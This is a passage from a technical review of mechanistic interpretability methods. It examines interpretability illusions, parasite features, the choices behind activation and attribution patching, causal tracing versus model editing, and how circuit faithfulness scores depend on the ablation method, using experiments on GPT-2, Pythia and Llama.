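In an earlier debate over a similar question, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that swapping activations along a learned direction can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. They called this an interpretability illusion.

For example, an activation might have two coordinates, $u$ and $w$. The coordinate $u$ is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, but nothing later in the network depends on it, so swapping its value between inputs doesn't change the output. The output would change if $w$ were not 0, but $w$ is 0 on every real input, so swapping it has no effect either.

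Swapping the position along the diagonal between the two axes, with (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, gives (0, 1). The output changes because $w$ is now 1. The diagonal thus appears to control the output, although the network never uses $u$ and never activates $w$ on its own. A search for directions with the right effect may well choose this diagonal.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the disagreement that followed. Makelov and colleagues consider such a direction unfaithful because it uses the null space, the part of the activation that later layers ignore. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the true direction of a feature may also lie partly in the null space. Geiger is an author of both the Makelov and Wu papers.

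A network that writes a feature along the diagonal illustrates the reply's point. Its activation is (−1, −1) for one kind of input and (1, 1) for the other, and later layers read only $w$. Here the diagonal does carry the feature, even though $u$ is still in the null space. A rule against using the null space would wrongly reject the diagonal.

Both sides can therefore accept the same facts about what happens after a swap, but they disagree about whether using the null space is enough to make an explanation unfaithful. The answer depends on what the explanation is for. Wu and colleagues argued that the directions found by distributed alignment search still let people predict and manipulate the model. By that standard, the diagonal is a good explanation in both networks. If the explanation should describe how the network processes real inputs, the diagonal is a good explanation only in the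 second network, where $w$ varies with the feature.

Méloux and colleagues think the debate is resolved once people state which of these goals they have. This seems right, but IIA is the same in either case. A high IIA shows that an intervention works, but researchers need further evidence to show that the model normally uses the same pathway.

### Parasite features

The illusion depends on a coordinate that is always zero on real inputs, so checking for dormant pathways might avoid it. That check can miss the broader problem described in *Parasite Features*, where two directions can both be active on ordinary inputs. A discriminative direction separates two kinds of input, and a steering direction controls some aspect of the output. The alignment map connects the two directions, although the network does not. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

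They illustrate it with a language model that has learned to match verbs to subjects, as in "The key next to the counter is" and "The keys next to the counter are". Suppose a coordinate $s$ controls the verb, which is singular when $s$ is negative and plural when it is positive. Adding a neuron $g$ that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing connections, doesn't change the model's output on any input.

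The false hypothesis is that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Both subjects are singular, so let $s$ be −1 for both. The activations $(g, s)$ are (−1, −1) for the man and (1, −1) for the woman.

A linear map can use $g$ and $s - g$ as coordinates. With the man as the base, the coordinates are −1 and 0. Replacing the first with the woman's value gives 1 and 0, and converting back gives $g = 1$ and $s = 1$. The model now continues with "are". With the woman as the base and the man as the source, $s$ becomes −3 and the verb is singular. Changing the gender therefore seems to change the verb, although $g$ is connected to nothing.

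The reason is that a linear map can read one direction and write to another. When one swaps a single coordinate, the new activation is

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, w$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, $r$ is the direction the map reads, and $w$ is the direction it writes to. In the example, $r$ is the gender direction, while $w$ moves gender and number together. For a rotation, $r$ and $w$ must be the same. The best a rotation can do here is to use a diagonal, which moves $s$ from −1 to 0 and no further. If the gender neuron took the values −3 and 3 instead, the same rotation would move $s$ to 2 and the verb would become plural.

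Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs are separated well enough. Let $\kappa$ be how far a swap moves the activation along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative direction. The map needs a $\kappa$ that satisfies

$$2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}\,\kappa > \varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{spread}}\,\kappa < \varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$$

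The first condition ensures that a swap between the two kinds of input changes the output. Here $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$ is the minimum distance between the two kinds, $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is the largest value of any input along the steering direction, and $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the threshold at which the output changes. The second condition ensures that a swap within one kind does not change the output. Inputs of the same kind differ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$, and every input is at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ away from the threshold. A similar theorem holds for rotations, but it requires a much wider separation because a rotation cannot amplify the difference.

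The gender example has a weakness. Even without a swap, the hypothesis predicts "are" after "The woman next to the counter", but the model continues with "is", so anyone who checked the model's ordinary answers would reject the hypothesis. The proof also relies on the network giving the algorithm's answers before any swap.

Network B, which has an extra neuron, avoids this weakness because it always gives the right total. Its hidden neurons hold $a$, $b + c$ and $b$, and the third has no effect on the output. The claim that the network computes $a + b$ first is false, but it still passes the test under a linear change of coordinates. Suppose the first new coordinate is the sum of the first and third neurons, and the other two are the second and third neurons unchanged. On the base input (1, 3, 5), the coordinates are 4, 8 and 3. Swapping in the first coordinate from (4, 5, 6) gives 9, 8 and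 3, which corresponds to neuron values of 6, 8 and 3. The network then outputs $6 + 8 = 14$. Under the false claim, the total should also be $9 + 5 = 14$. The two totals match for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 1 with a linear map.

### Gender, carrying and sentiment in real language models

Real language models don't have inert neurons added to them, but they do contain many directions that separate inputs. Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in these models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the whole activation, applied an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, and then swapped one of the two.

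They first tested the gender hypothesis on Pythia-1B, with 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 for testing. The score is the average logarithm of how much the swap raises the odds of the intended verb form over the other one. The more flexible maps had strong effects across the layers and outperformed rotations. Two other models gave these results at their best layers:

| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus linear map |
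|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A score of 2.83 means the swap made the intended form about 17 times as likely relative to the other. For comparison, the flexible map scored 4.3 on real number agreement in Pythia-1B. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did at least as well as the flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues mention that the rotations may be picking up parasite features in that model, but they did not investigate this.

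The second experiment matters more, because no researcher would propose that gender controls verb number. It concerns how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, which it does correctly more than 99% of the time. MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, had suggested that models might use a carry variable, which is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9. If so, replacing the variable's value in $27 + 64$ with its value from $18 + 11$, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

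Rotations could not find such a variable, but the flexible maps could. A researcher might have reported this as the discovery of a non-obvious carry feature. Sutter and colleagues give several reasons to think it is a parasite:

- They moved activations to many points in the plane of the two chosen coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. The sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For real number agreement, each kind of sentence was already in the region that produces its own verb form.
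- When they removed this plane from the activation, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13.
- They trained new maps to make the carry variable change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. Every one of these maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time.

The last result is the most convincing. There is no reason for a model to add 3 whenever the last digits carry, yet the search found a "feature" that does this. Finding one that adds 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model has a carry feature of the proposed kind. The removal experiment is less conclusive, since other parts of a model can compensate for a missing component, as the backup name mover heads do in GPT-2 small. Llama may also store the carry in a non-linear form, which Sutter and colleagues do not rule out.

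A third experiment used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by a request for the overall sentiment. The search linked the topic of the sentence, entertainment or food, to the sentiment in the model's answer. On words absent from training, swapping the topic increased the odds of the target sentiment over the other 37-fold on average.

### Can restrictions rescue the test?

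Allowing only simple maps helps avoid these results. Rotations failed to find the carry feature, and linear maps did not give the near-perfect scores on untrained Pythia models that non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that a model stores the feature linearly. But simple maps do not exclude parasite features, and they can miss real ones. A rotation could fail to find a carry feature either because the feature does not exist or because the model stores it on a curve.

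Another response is to require that an alignment work on unfamiliar inputs. In the Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues kept the two sets of names separate, the non-linear map no longer generalised and IIA was low. A lookup table should fail this check, so it is worth running. The check is much less useful against parasite features, because a sentence's topic is easy to recognise even when the words are new, and the simple rule linking topic to sentiment still applies. The sentiment experiment passed this kind of check.

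Prior theory can exclude absurd hypotheses, such as the one about gender, but it gives less protection against plausible ones. People learn to carry at school, so a carry variable seems natural to look for in a model that adds, and a high score would have seemed to confirm it. Theory is more useful if it makes a further prediction, such as that removing the feature harms addition or that activations along its direction already vary with the carry on ordinary inputs.

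A good safeguard is to run the same search on claims that should fail. Researchers can use an untrained model, or keep the model and change the algorithm, as in the experiment with amounts other than 10. If the false claim scores as well as the original, the score is weak evidence about the model. Changing the algorithm is the better control for parasite features, because these rely on directions that a model may acquire only through training.

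## How the choice of replacement changes which parts of a model look important

An alignment search needs an algorithm to test, but researchers often don't have one yet and only want to know which layers or attention heads a model relies on for a task. They usually find out by patching, replacing one component's activation at a time and measuring how much the output changes. The choice of replacement can change which components appear important.

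### What a patching effect measures

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its activation from the clean run.

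If the last run moves the answer from "Rome" back towards "Paris", the component matters. The size of the effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. A negative effect means that the component works against the right answer. Some researchers instead report how much the probability of "Paris" rises.

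Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where language models store facts. The method adds random noise to the first-layer input vectors for the words that name the subject, so it needs no second prompt. In one example, adding noise to "The Space Needle" lowers the probability that the model continues "is in the city of" with "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Researchers then restore activations from the run without noise to see which ones bring "Seattle" back.

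A patch normally affects everything downstream. In path patching, researchers let the new activation reach only one chosen component. Heimersheim and Nanda explain when this helps in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Suppose patching head A changes the output. A may act only through a later head B, or it may act directly while B reads from A and adjusts the result. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only if A acts directly.

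### Restoring and corrupting

The three runs above use denoising, which restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. The direction makes no difference in Network A, which adds three numbers. Swapping $h_1$ between (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6) changes the total by 5 either way, because the network adds its two neurons.

The direction of patching matters when components interact. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component C depends on A and B. All three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

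| Patch | C needs both A and B (AND) | C needs only A or B (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| restore A in the corrupted run | C stays off | C turns on |
| corrupt A in the clean run | C turns off | C stays on |

Restoring A tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting A tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. In the AND circuit, A and B are each necessary but not sufficient, while in the OR circuit each is sufficient but not necessary. Someone who patches one component at a time in only one direction will therefore miss both A and B in one of these circuits.

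Transformers contain both arrangements. A head that relies on an earlier head's output is like an AND circuit, while the name movers and their backups are like an OR circuit. Backups usually compensate only partly. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that backups made up about 70% of a lost contribution, so removing the original component still has some effect.

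A component can count as "sufficient" here even if it depends on other components, because its activation from the clean run already reflects everything that earlier layers computed from the clean prompt. For example, a circuit might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by having a head copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer combine the two words. Restoring the neuron alone would bring back "Prize", although the neuron could not have produced it without the head.

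Restoring clean activations can also make the wrong components look important. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looked for heads that resolve conflicts between contradictory examples in a prompt. Restoring a clean activation in a head that only detects the conflict leaves no conflict to resolve, so that head looks like part of the resolution. The paper therefore measured each head's direct contribution to the logits instead.

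### Noise against matched prompts

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of these choices. On the same models and tasks, they compared noise with token replacement, which swaps key words for similar ones, and they compared probability with logit difference.

The first experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. When the prompts were corrupted with noise, the effect of restoring layers peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the theory that models recall facts in their early and middle MLP layers. With token replacement, the peak almost disappeared. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

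This gap can reverse, so no fixed correction would remove it. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, token replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. The two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects, and restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. Such a result should be attributed to the group of layers rather than to the middle one.

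For attention heads, Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The tasks were indirect object identification and completing a sentence with a later year. Their lists of detected heads overlap as follows:

| Task and metric | Only with token replacement | With both | Only with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| indirect object, logit difference | 0 | 7 | 1 |
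| indirect object, probability | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| later year, logit difference | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The disagreement is minor in the top row and serious in the bottom row. The estimated effects of some heads changed sign. Wang and colleagues report that one early head helps with indirect object identification, but it appeared to harm the task under noise. On the later-year task, another head appeared harmful under noise when measured by logit difference but helpful when measured by probability.

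Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. On clean sentences, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When token replacement swapped the two names' roles, these heads attended to the other name in the same way, so the mechanism still worked. Under noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after token replacement. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory.

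Probability has a simpler flaw because it cannot fall below zero. After token replacement, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027, and one head known to work against the right name went undetected because it lowered the average by only 0.022. Logit difference has no such floor and detected the head. The choice of metric also affected which words seemed important in GPT-2 XL. Under noise, the last token of the subject had 1.74 times the total effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

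The results also depended heavily on which word was corrupted. With the second "John" corrupted in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", every method and metric missed at least two of the three name movers. Replacing the first two names with unrelated ones revealed all three by logit difference, but none of the heads that detect the repetition or redirect attention.

These two results are compatible because a patch traces only what differs between the prompts. Changing the second "John" traces which name is repeated, and changing the first two names traces what the names are. The results from noise and token replacement are harder to reconcile this way, because both tests in GPT-2 XL addressed the same claim about where a model recalls facts, and only the noise results clearly supported it.

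Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement and logit difference where possible. *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) describes normalised logit difference as standard. However, a corrupted model is usually confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and increase the logit difference, which looks like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the correct and wrong answers separately.

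### Estimating the effect with a gradient

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. If $M(a)$ is the output score as a function of one component's activation $a$, and $a'$ is the replacement, the exact effect and the estimate are

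$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a) \qquad\qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

The estimate is a first-order approximation, so it ignores the curvature of $M$ and assumes that the slope at $a$ stays the same all the way to $a'$.

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of a patch, can miss an important component. The first is saturation. When attention is split between two tokens, the weight on one of them is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its score minus the other's. If a patch changes $s$ from 6 to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.119. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the estimated fall is only 0.02. The second is cancellation. If a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total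 to 0.01.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and exact patching effects for the edges of a small model that completes Python documentation. The exact effects explained only 27% of the variance in the estimates. Even so, ranking edges by estimated effect recovered previously published circuits better overall than an established search based on exact patching. Matching published circuits is therefore weak evidence that a method measures patching effects accurately. Syed and colleagues also point out that the published circuits are imperfect.

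The size of the error depends heavily on the model and the task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested fourteen combinations and found that the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the exact effects. In GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching.

Adding a curvature term in five small steps cut the error on that task from 18% to 3%. In Pythia-410M, the same five-step correction lowered the error from 22% to 18%, but a single-step version raised it to 47%.

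*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a similar contrast between two models that control robots. In one, the estimates from attribution patching correlated with the exact effects at 0.946. In the other, attribution patching predicted that changes to direction words would have the largest positive effect, but exact patching gave a negative effect. Checking the approximation on one model therefore does not justify using it on another.

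*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so measuring a few components exactly can correct much of the error. Kramár and colleagues recommend exact patching for the components with the highest estimates. This removes false positives but cannot find components that the estimates missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to bound how much was missed.

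### Finding a fact and editing it

The editing method ROME makes a model state a new fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, chosen using average causal tracing results. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits to a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew.

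Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The second comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2%. Locating facts by setting activations to zero instead of using noise did not help either.

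The link was strongest for an artificial task designed to resemble tracing. In this task, the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise added to the subject. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing identifies activations that carry enough information to restore an answer, while editing changes weights. Layers add information to the residual stream gradually, so an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

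This is a good defence of using tracing to follow information through a model, but it does not establish that tracing shows which weights store a fact. As in the "Nobel Peace" example, a restored activation may contain information that earlier layers produced. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats the place where a signal takes effect and the parameters that produce it as separate targets. Tracing is also shaky evidence of how information moves through a model, since the peak in GPT-2 XL nearly vanished when Zhang and Nanda replaced noise with matched prompts.

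Successful edits do not confirm a location either, because edits elsewhere may work just as well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* presents a search for the best possible edit at a chosen location and describes a case where the evidence from editing looked strong although the localisation was clearly wrong.

### One name for several operations

Papers use the name "activation patching" for many of these choices, so the name alone doesn't tell readers which replacement was used. Bereska and Gavves use it for replacing activations with zeros, averages, random noise or values from another run. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, still include zeros and averages. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses it for inserting activations averaged over many clean runs into a corrupted run.

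*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) lists causal tracing, causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention as other names for activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the name "causal tracing" because some people use it only for activation patching with noise, while others use it for any restoration of clean activations.

Geiger and colleagues propose using "activation patch" only for interchange interventions. This would separate patching from ablation with zeros or averages, but most of the disagreements above would remain, because restoring A and corrupting A are both interchange interventions, and so are patches that follow from corrupting different names.

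Swapping a whole activation and swapping only its position along a learned direction are both interchange interventions. When *Whose Effect Is It?* held the attention weights fixed, whole swaps kept 90% of their effect. For swaps along a learned direction, the effect that bypassed the expected route went mostly through those weights. Even under the stricter definition, a paper reporting a patching effect needs to state the direction, the prompts, the metric and how much of the activation it replaced.

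## Circuit scores that depend on how the rest of the model is removed

Patching tests components one at a time, but a claim about a circuit covers many components together. To test it, researchers leave the circuit intact, replace everything outside it, and compare the output with the full model's. For the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, they overwrite the other 118 heads, so the choice of replacement affects most of the model's attention heads.

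### How a circuit gets its score

The replacements are the usual ones for ablation: zeros, means or activations from another prompt (resampling). The circuit's own components still compute normally, but some of their inputs are now replacements. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, place the result on a scale with two reference points:

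$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every part of the model is replaced.

Suppose the full model favours the correct name by 4 logits. The replacements come from prompts in which the other name is correct, so the empty circuit gives −4. A circuit that gives 2 then scores $(2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75$. Wang and colleagues did not subtract this baseline when they calculated their 87%, and by their formula the same circuit would score $2/4$, or 50%. The two formulas agree if the replacements are means that favour neither name, because the empty circuit then gives 0.

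Scores can also fall outside 0 to 1. A circuit that omits the heads working against the right name might give 5 logits and score 1.125. It is no better than a circuit that scores 0.875, because both miss the full model's output by the same amount.

### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that anyone who tests a circuit this way has to make:

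- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to replace a component's whole output, single edges or entire paths;
- which replacement values to use;
- whether to replace them at every token position or only at some;
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else.

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

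Miller and colleagues then retested three published circuits. For one of these, Wang and colleagues had replaced whole attention heads with their mean activations and treated token positions separately. Replacing edges instead of heads raised that circuit's score substantially. Resampled activations gave lower scores than means, and ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. Depending on the combination of methods, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version with edges and specific positions, which Miller and colleagues consider closest to the original hypothesis, had a median score well above 100%.

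The score depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $1.75/2.5$, or 70%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50% and 150%, gives 100%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations.

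The other two circuits were just as sensitive. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer model, and when Miller and colleagues replaced edges, it performed much better with mean values than with resampled ones. The other helps Pythia-2.8B name the sport an athlete plays. Under resampling it was right 0% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, because the replacements came from athletes in a different sport. Its discoverers only wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, so this result does not refute their findings.

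### The replacement sets part of the task

Setting a component's output to zero deletes everything it carries, while replacing it with a mean or a resampled value deletes only what varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Resampling that connection changes nothing, so a circuit tested that way can leave it out, but setting it to zero breaks the computation.

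Arthur Conmy and colleagues had tested three automated search methods against a correct answer that included this connection. All three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, and they appeared to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the answer that fits resampling instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

A small example shows how the replacement can reverse a ranking. Suppose a neuron receives $x_1$, $x_2$ and a constant $b$, and outputs $x_1 + x_2 + b - 5$, or 0 if that is negative. The variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 or 2 with equal probability, and $b$ is 5 on every prompt, so the full model always outputs $x_1 + x_2$. Two circuits each keep two of the three connections:

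| Circuit keeps | Output under resampling | Average error | Output with zeros | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $x_1$ and $b$ | $x_1$ plus a random $x_2$ | 0.5 | $x_1$ | 1.5 |

The first circuit scores better under resample ablation, and the second scores better under zero ablation. Which is the better circuit depends on whether supplying the constant is part of the task. Miller and colleagues make the same point about language models: "The ablation partly determines the task." For indirect object identification, they recommend zero ablation when the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation is better for studying how the model picks the right name, given that it will output one.

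The faithfulness score therefore measures different quantities depending on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. A circuit that scores 90% when they are replaced with their means and 20% when they are replaced with zeros may explain how the model chooses between names, but not everything it needs to produce one. Other choices in calculating the score are harder to interpret. For example, it is hard to see what question about GPT-2 would require averaging the percentages instead of dividing the averages.

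### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, and a score could be unreliable in absolute terms but still rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on fourteen tasks, four with pretrained language models that have published circuits and ten with small networks built to contain a known circuit. They compared only circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would naturally preserve more of the model's behaviour.

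Each circuit received two scores. Its faithfulness came from 100 validation prompts and was the negative of the average KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability the full model gives to answer $y$ and $q(y)$ is the circuit's. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. The second score, $Q$, came from 100 other prompts and was the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the full model. On the later-year task, which they call Greater-Than, $Q$ was instead the share of completions that gave a later year. Geng and colleagues call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness has the lower $Q$. They varied the replacement when computing faithfulness, but always used resampling for $Q$.

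In the first experiment, they made the candidates themselves by exchanging between one component and 75% of a known circuit for components outside it. No search algorithm was involved. In the four language-model tasks, these shares of candidate pairs were misranked:

| Task | Resampling | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| later year (Greater-Than) | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
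| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Even resampling misranked some pairs of circuits in all fourteen tasks. On Greater-Than, switching from resampling to zero ablation raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, about the rate expected by chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better zero-ablation score had a $Q$ 25.5 percentage points lower on average. For indirect objects, however, mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation.

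The second experiment used circuits from four search methods. One was edge attribution patching (EAP), and another was EAP-IG, a version that averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. ACDC removes edges one at a time and checks the output, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task. For the language-model tasks combined, the misranking rates were:

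| Search method | Resampling | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Replacing KL divergence with a logit or probability difference hardly changed the overall rate under resampling, which stayed between 16% and 18%.

The error rates under resampling, 13.2% to 24.4%, were higher than those for hand-edited circuits, but most of the errors were small. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, typically two answers out of 300 (100 prompts with three replacement prompts each). Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost at least 5 points. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference in $Q$, so some of the misranked pairs would probably change order again with another 100 prompts. The discovered circuits were also harder to tell apart. On indirect objects, EAP-IG circuits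 had an average $Q$ of 98%, while the averages for edited circuits ranged from 99% after one exchange to 48% after the largest edit.

### Restoring signals from the intact model

Geng and colleagues attribute many of the wrong rankings to what they call context distortion. The retained components still depend on signals from outside the circuit, such as the constant $b$ in the example above, and replacements that disturb these signals may affect two circuits differently.

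To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits from the second experiment that were misranked on both the validation and the test prompts and differed in $Q$ by at least 0.5 points. They left both circuits unchanged and restored some of the excluded signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals, restoring between 5% and 80% of the groups of excluded connections. They counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

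This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, a restoration at the 5% level was enough, and the typical restoration affected the inputs to a single component. Activations from a real prompt can therefore still be a poor context for a circuit processing a different prompt.

The result shows that the context can determine the order, but it is weaker evidence that distorted context is the usual cause of a wrong order. Geng and colleagues ran no matched controls, such as restoring signals at random in correctly ranked pairs to see how often the order became wrong. If two circuits have nearly equal scores, many small changes could reverse their order, and 50 attempts give plenty of chances to find one. Requiring success on separate prompts reduces the role of luck but does not replace a matched control.

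### A yardstick from the same family

$Q$ is itself a circuit score measured under resampling, so the study compares two scores from the same family. It doesn't compare either with a known true ranking, although the word "misranked" suggests that $Q$ provides one. The 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that KL divergence under zero ablation and correct completions under resampling often disagree. Someone who thought a circuit should work without any outside signals could take zero ablation as the standard and blame resampling for the same disagreement.

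Even with the same replacement, the two scores measure different things. Suppose the full model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.99 and 0.01. The first has a KL divergence of 0.02 but favors the wrong answer, while the second favors the right answer but has a divergence of 1.18. KL divergence therefore ranks the first circuit higher. This can reasonably be called a misranking if only the final answer matters, but the first circuit better reflects the full model's confidence.

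Geng and colleagues give reasons to take $Q$ seriously. The known circuits in the ten synthetic networks had a $Q$ of at least 97%, and $Q$ generally fell as they replaced more of a known circuit. But $Q$ is much less reliable near the top of the scale. EAP-IG circuits had a higher average $Q$ than the known circuit in nine of the ten networks, and tied with it in the tenth. The published circuit for Python documentation reached only 34%, and three of the four search methods did better on average. A higher $Q$ therefore does not guarantee that a circuit is closer to the real mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they established a failure relative to behaviour, not to the identity of the mechanism.

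Their practical conclusion holds despite this objection. A better search cannot help if the score used to select its results ranks them differently whenever the replacement changes. However, the study cannot determine which replacement gives the right ranking.

### Noise and near-zero denominators

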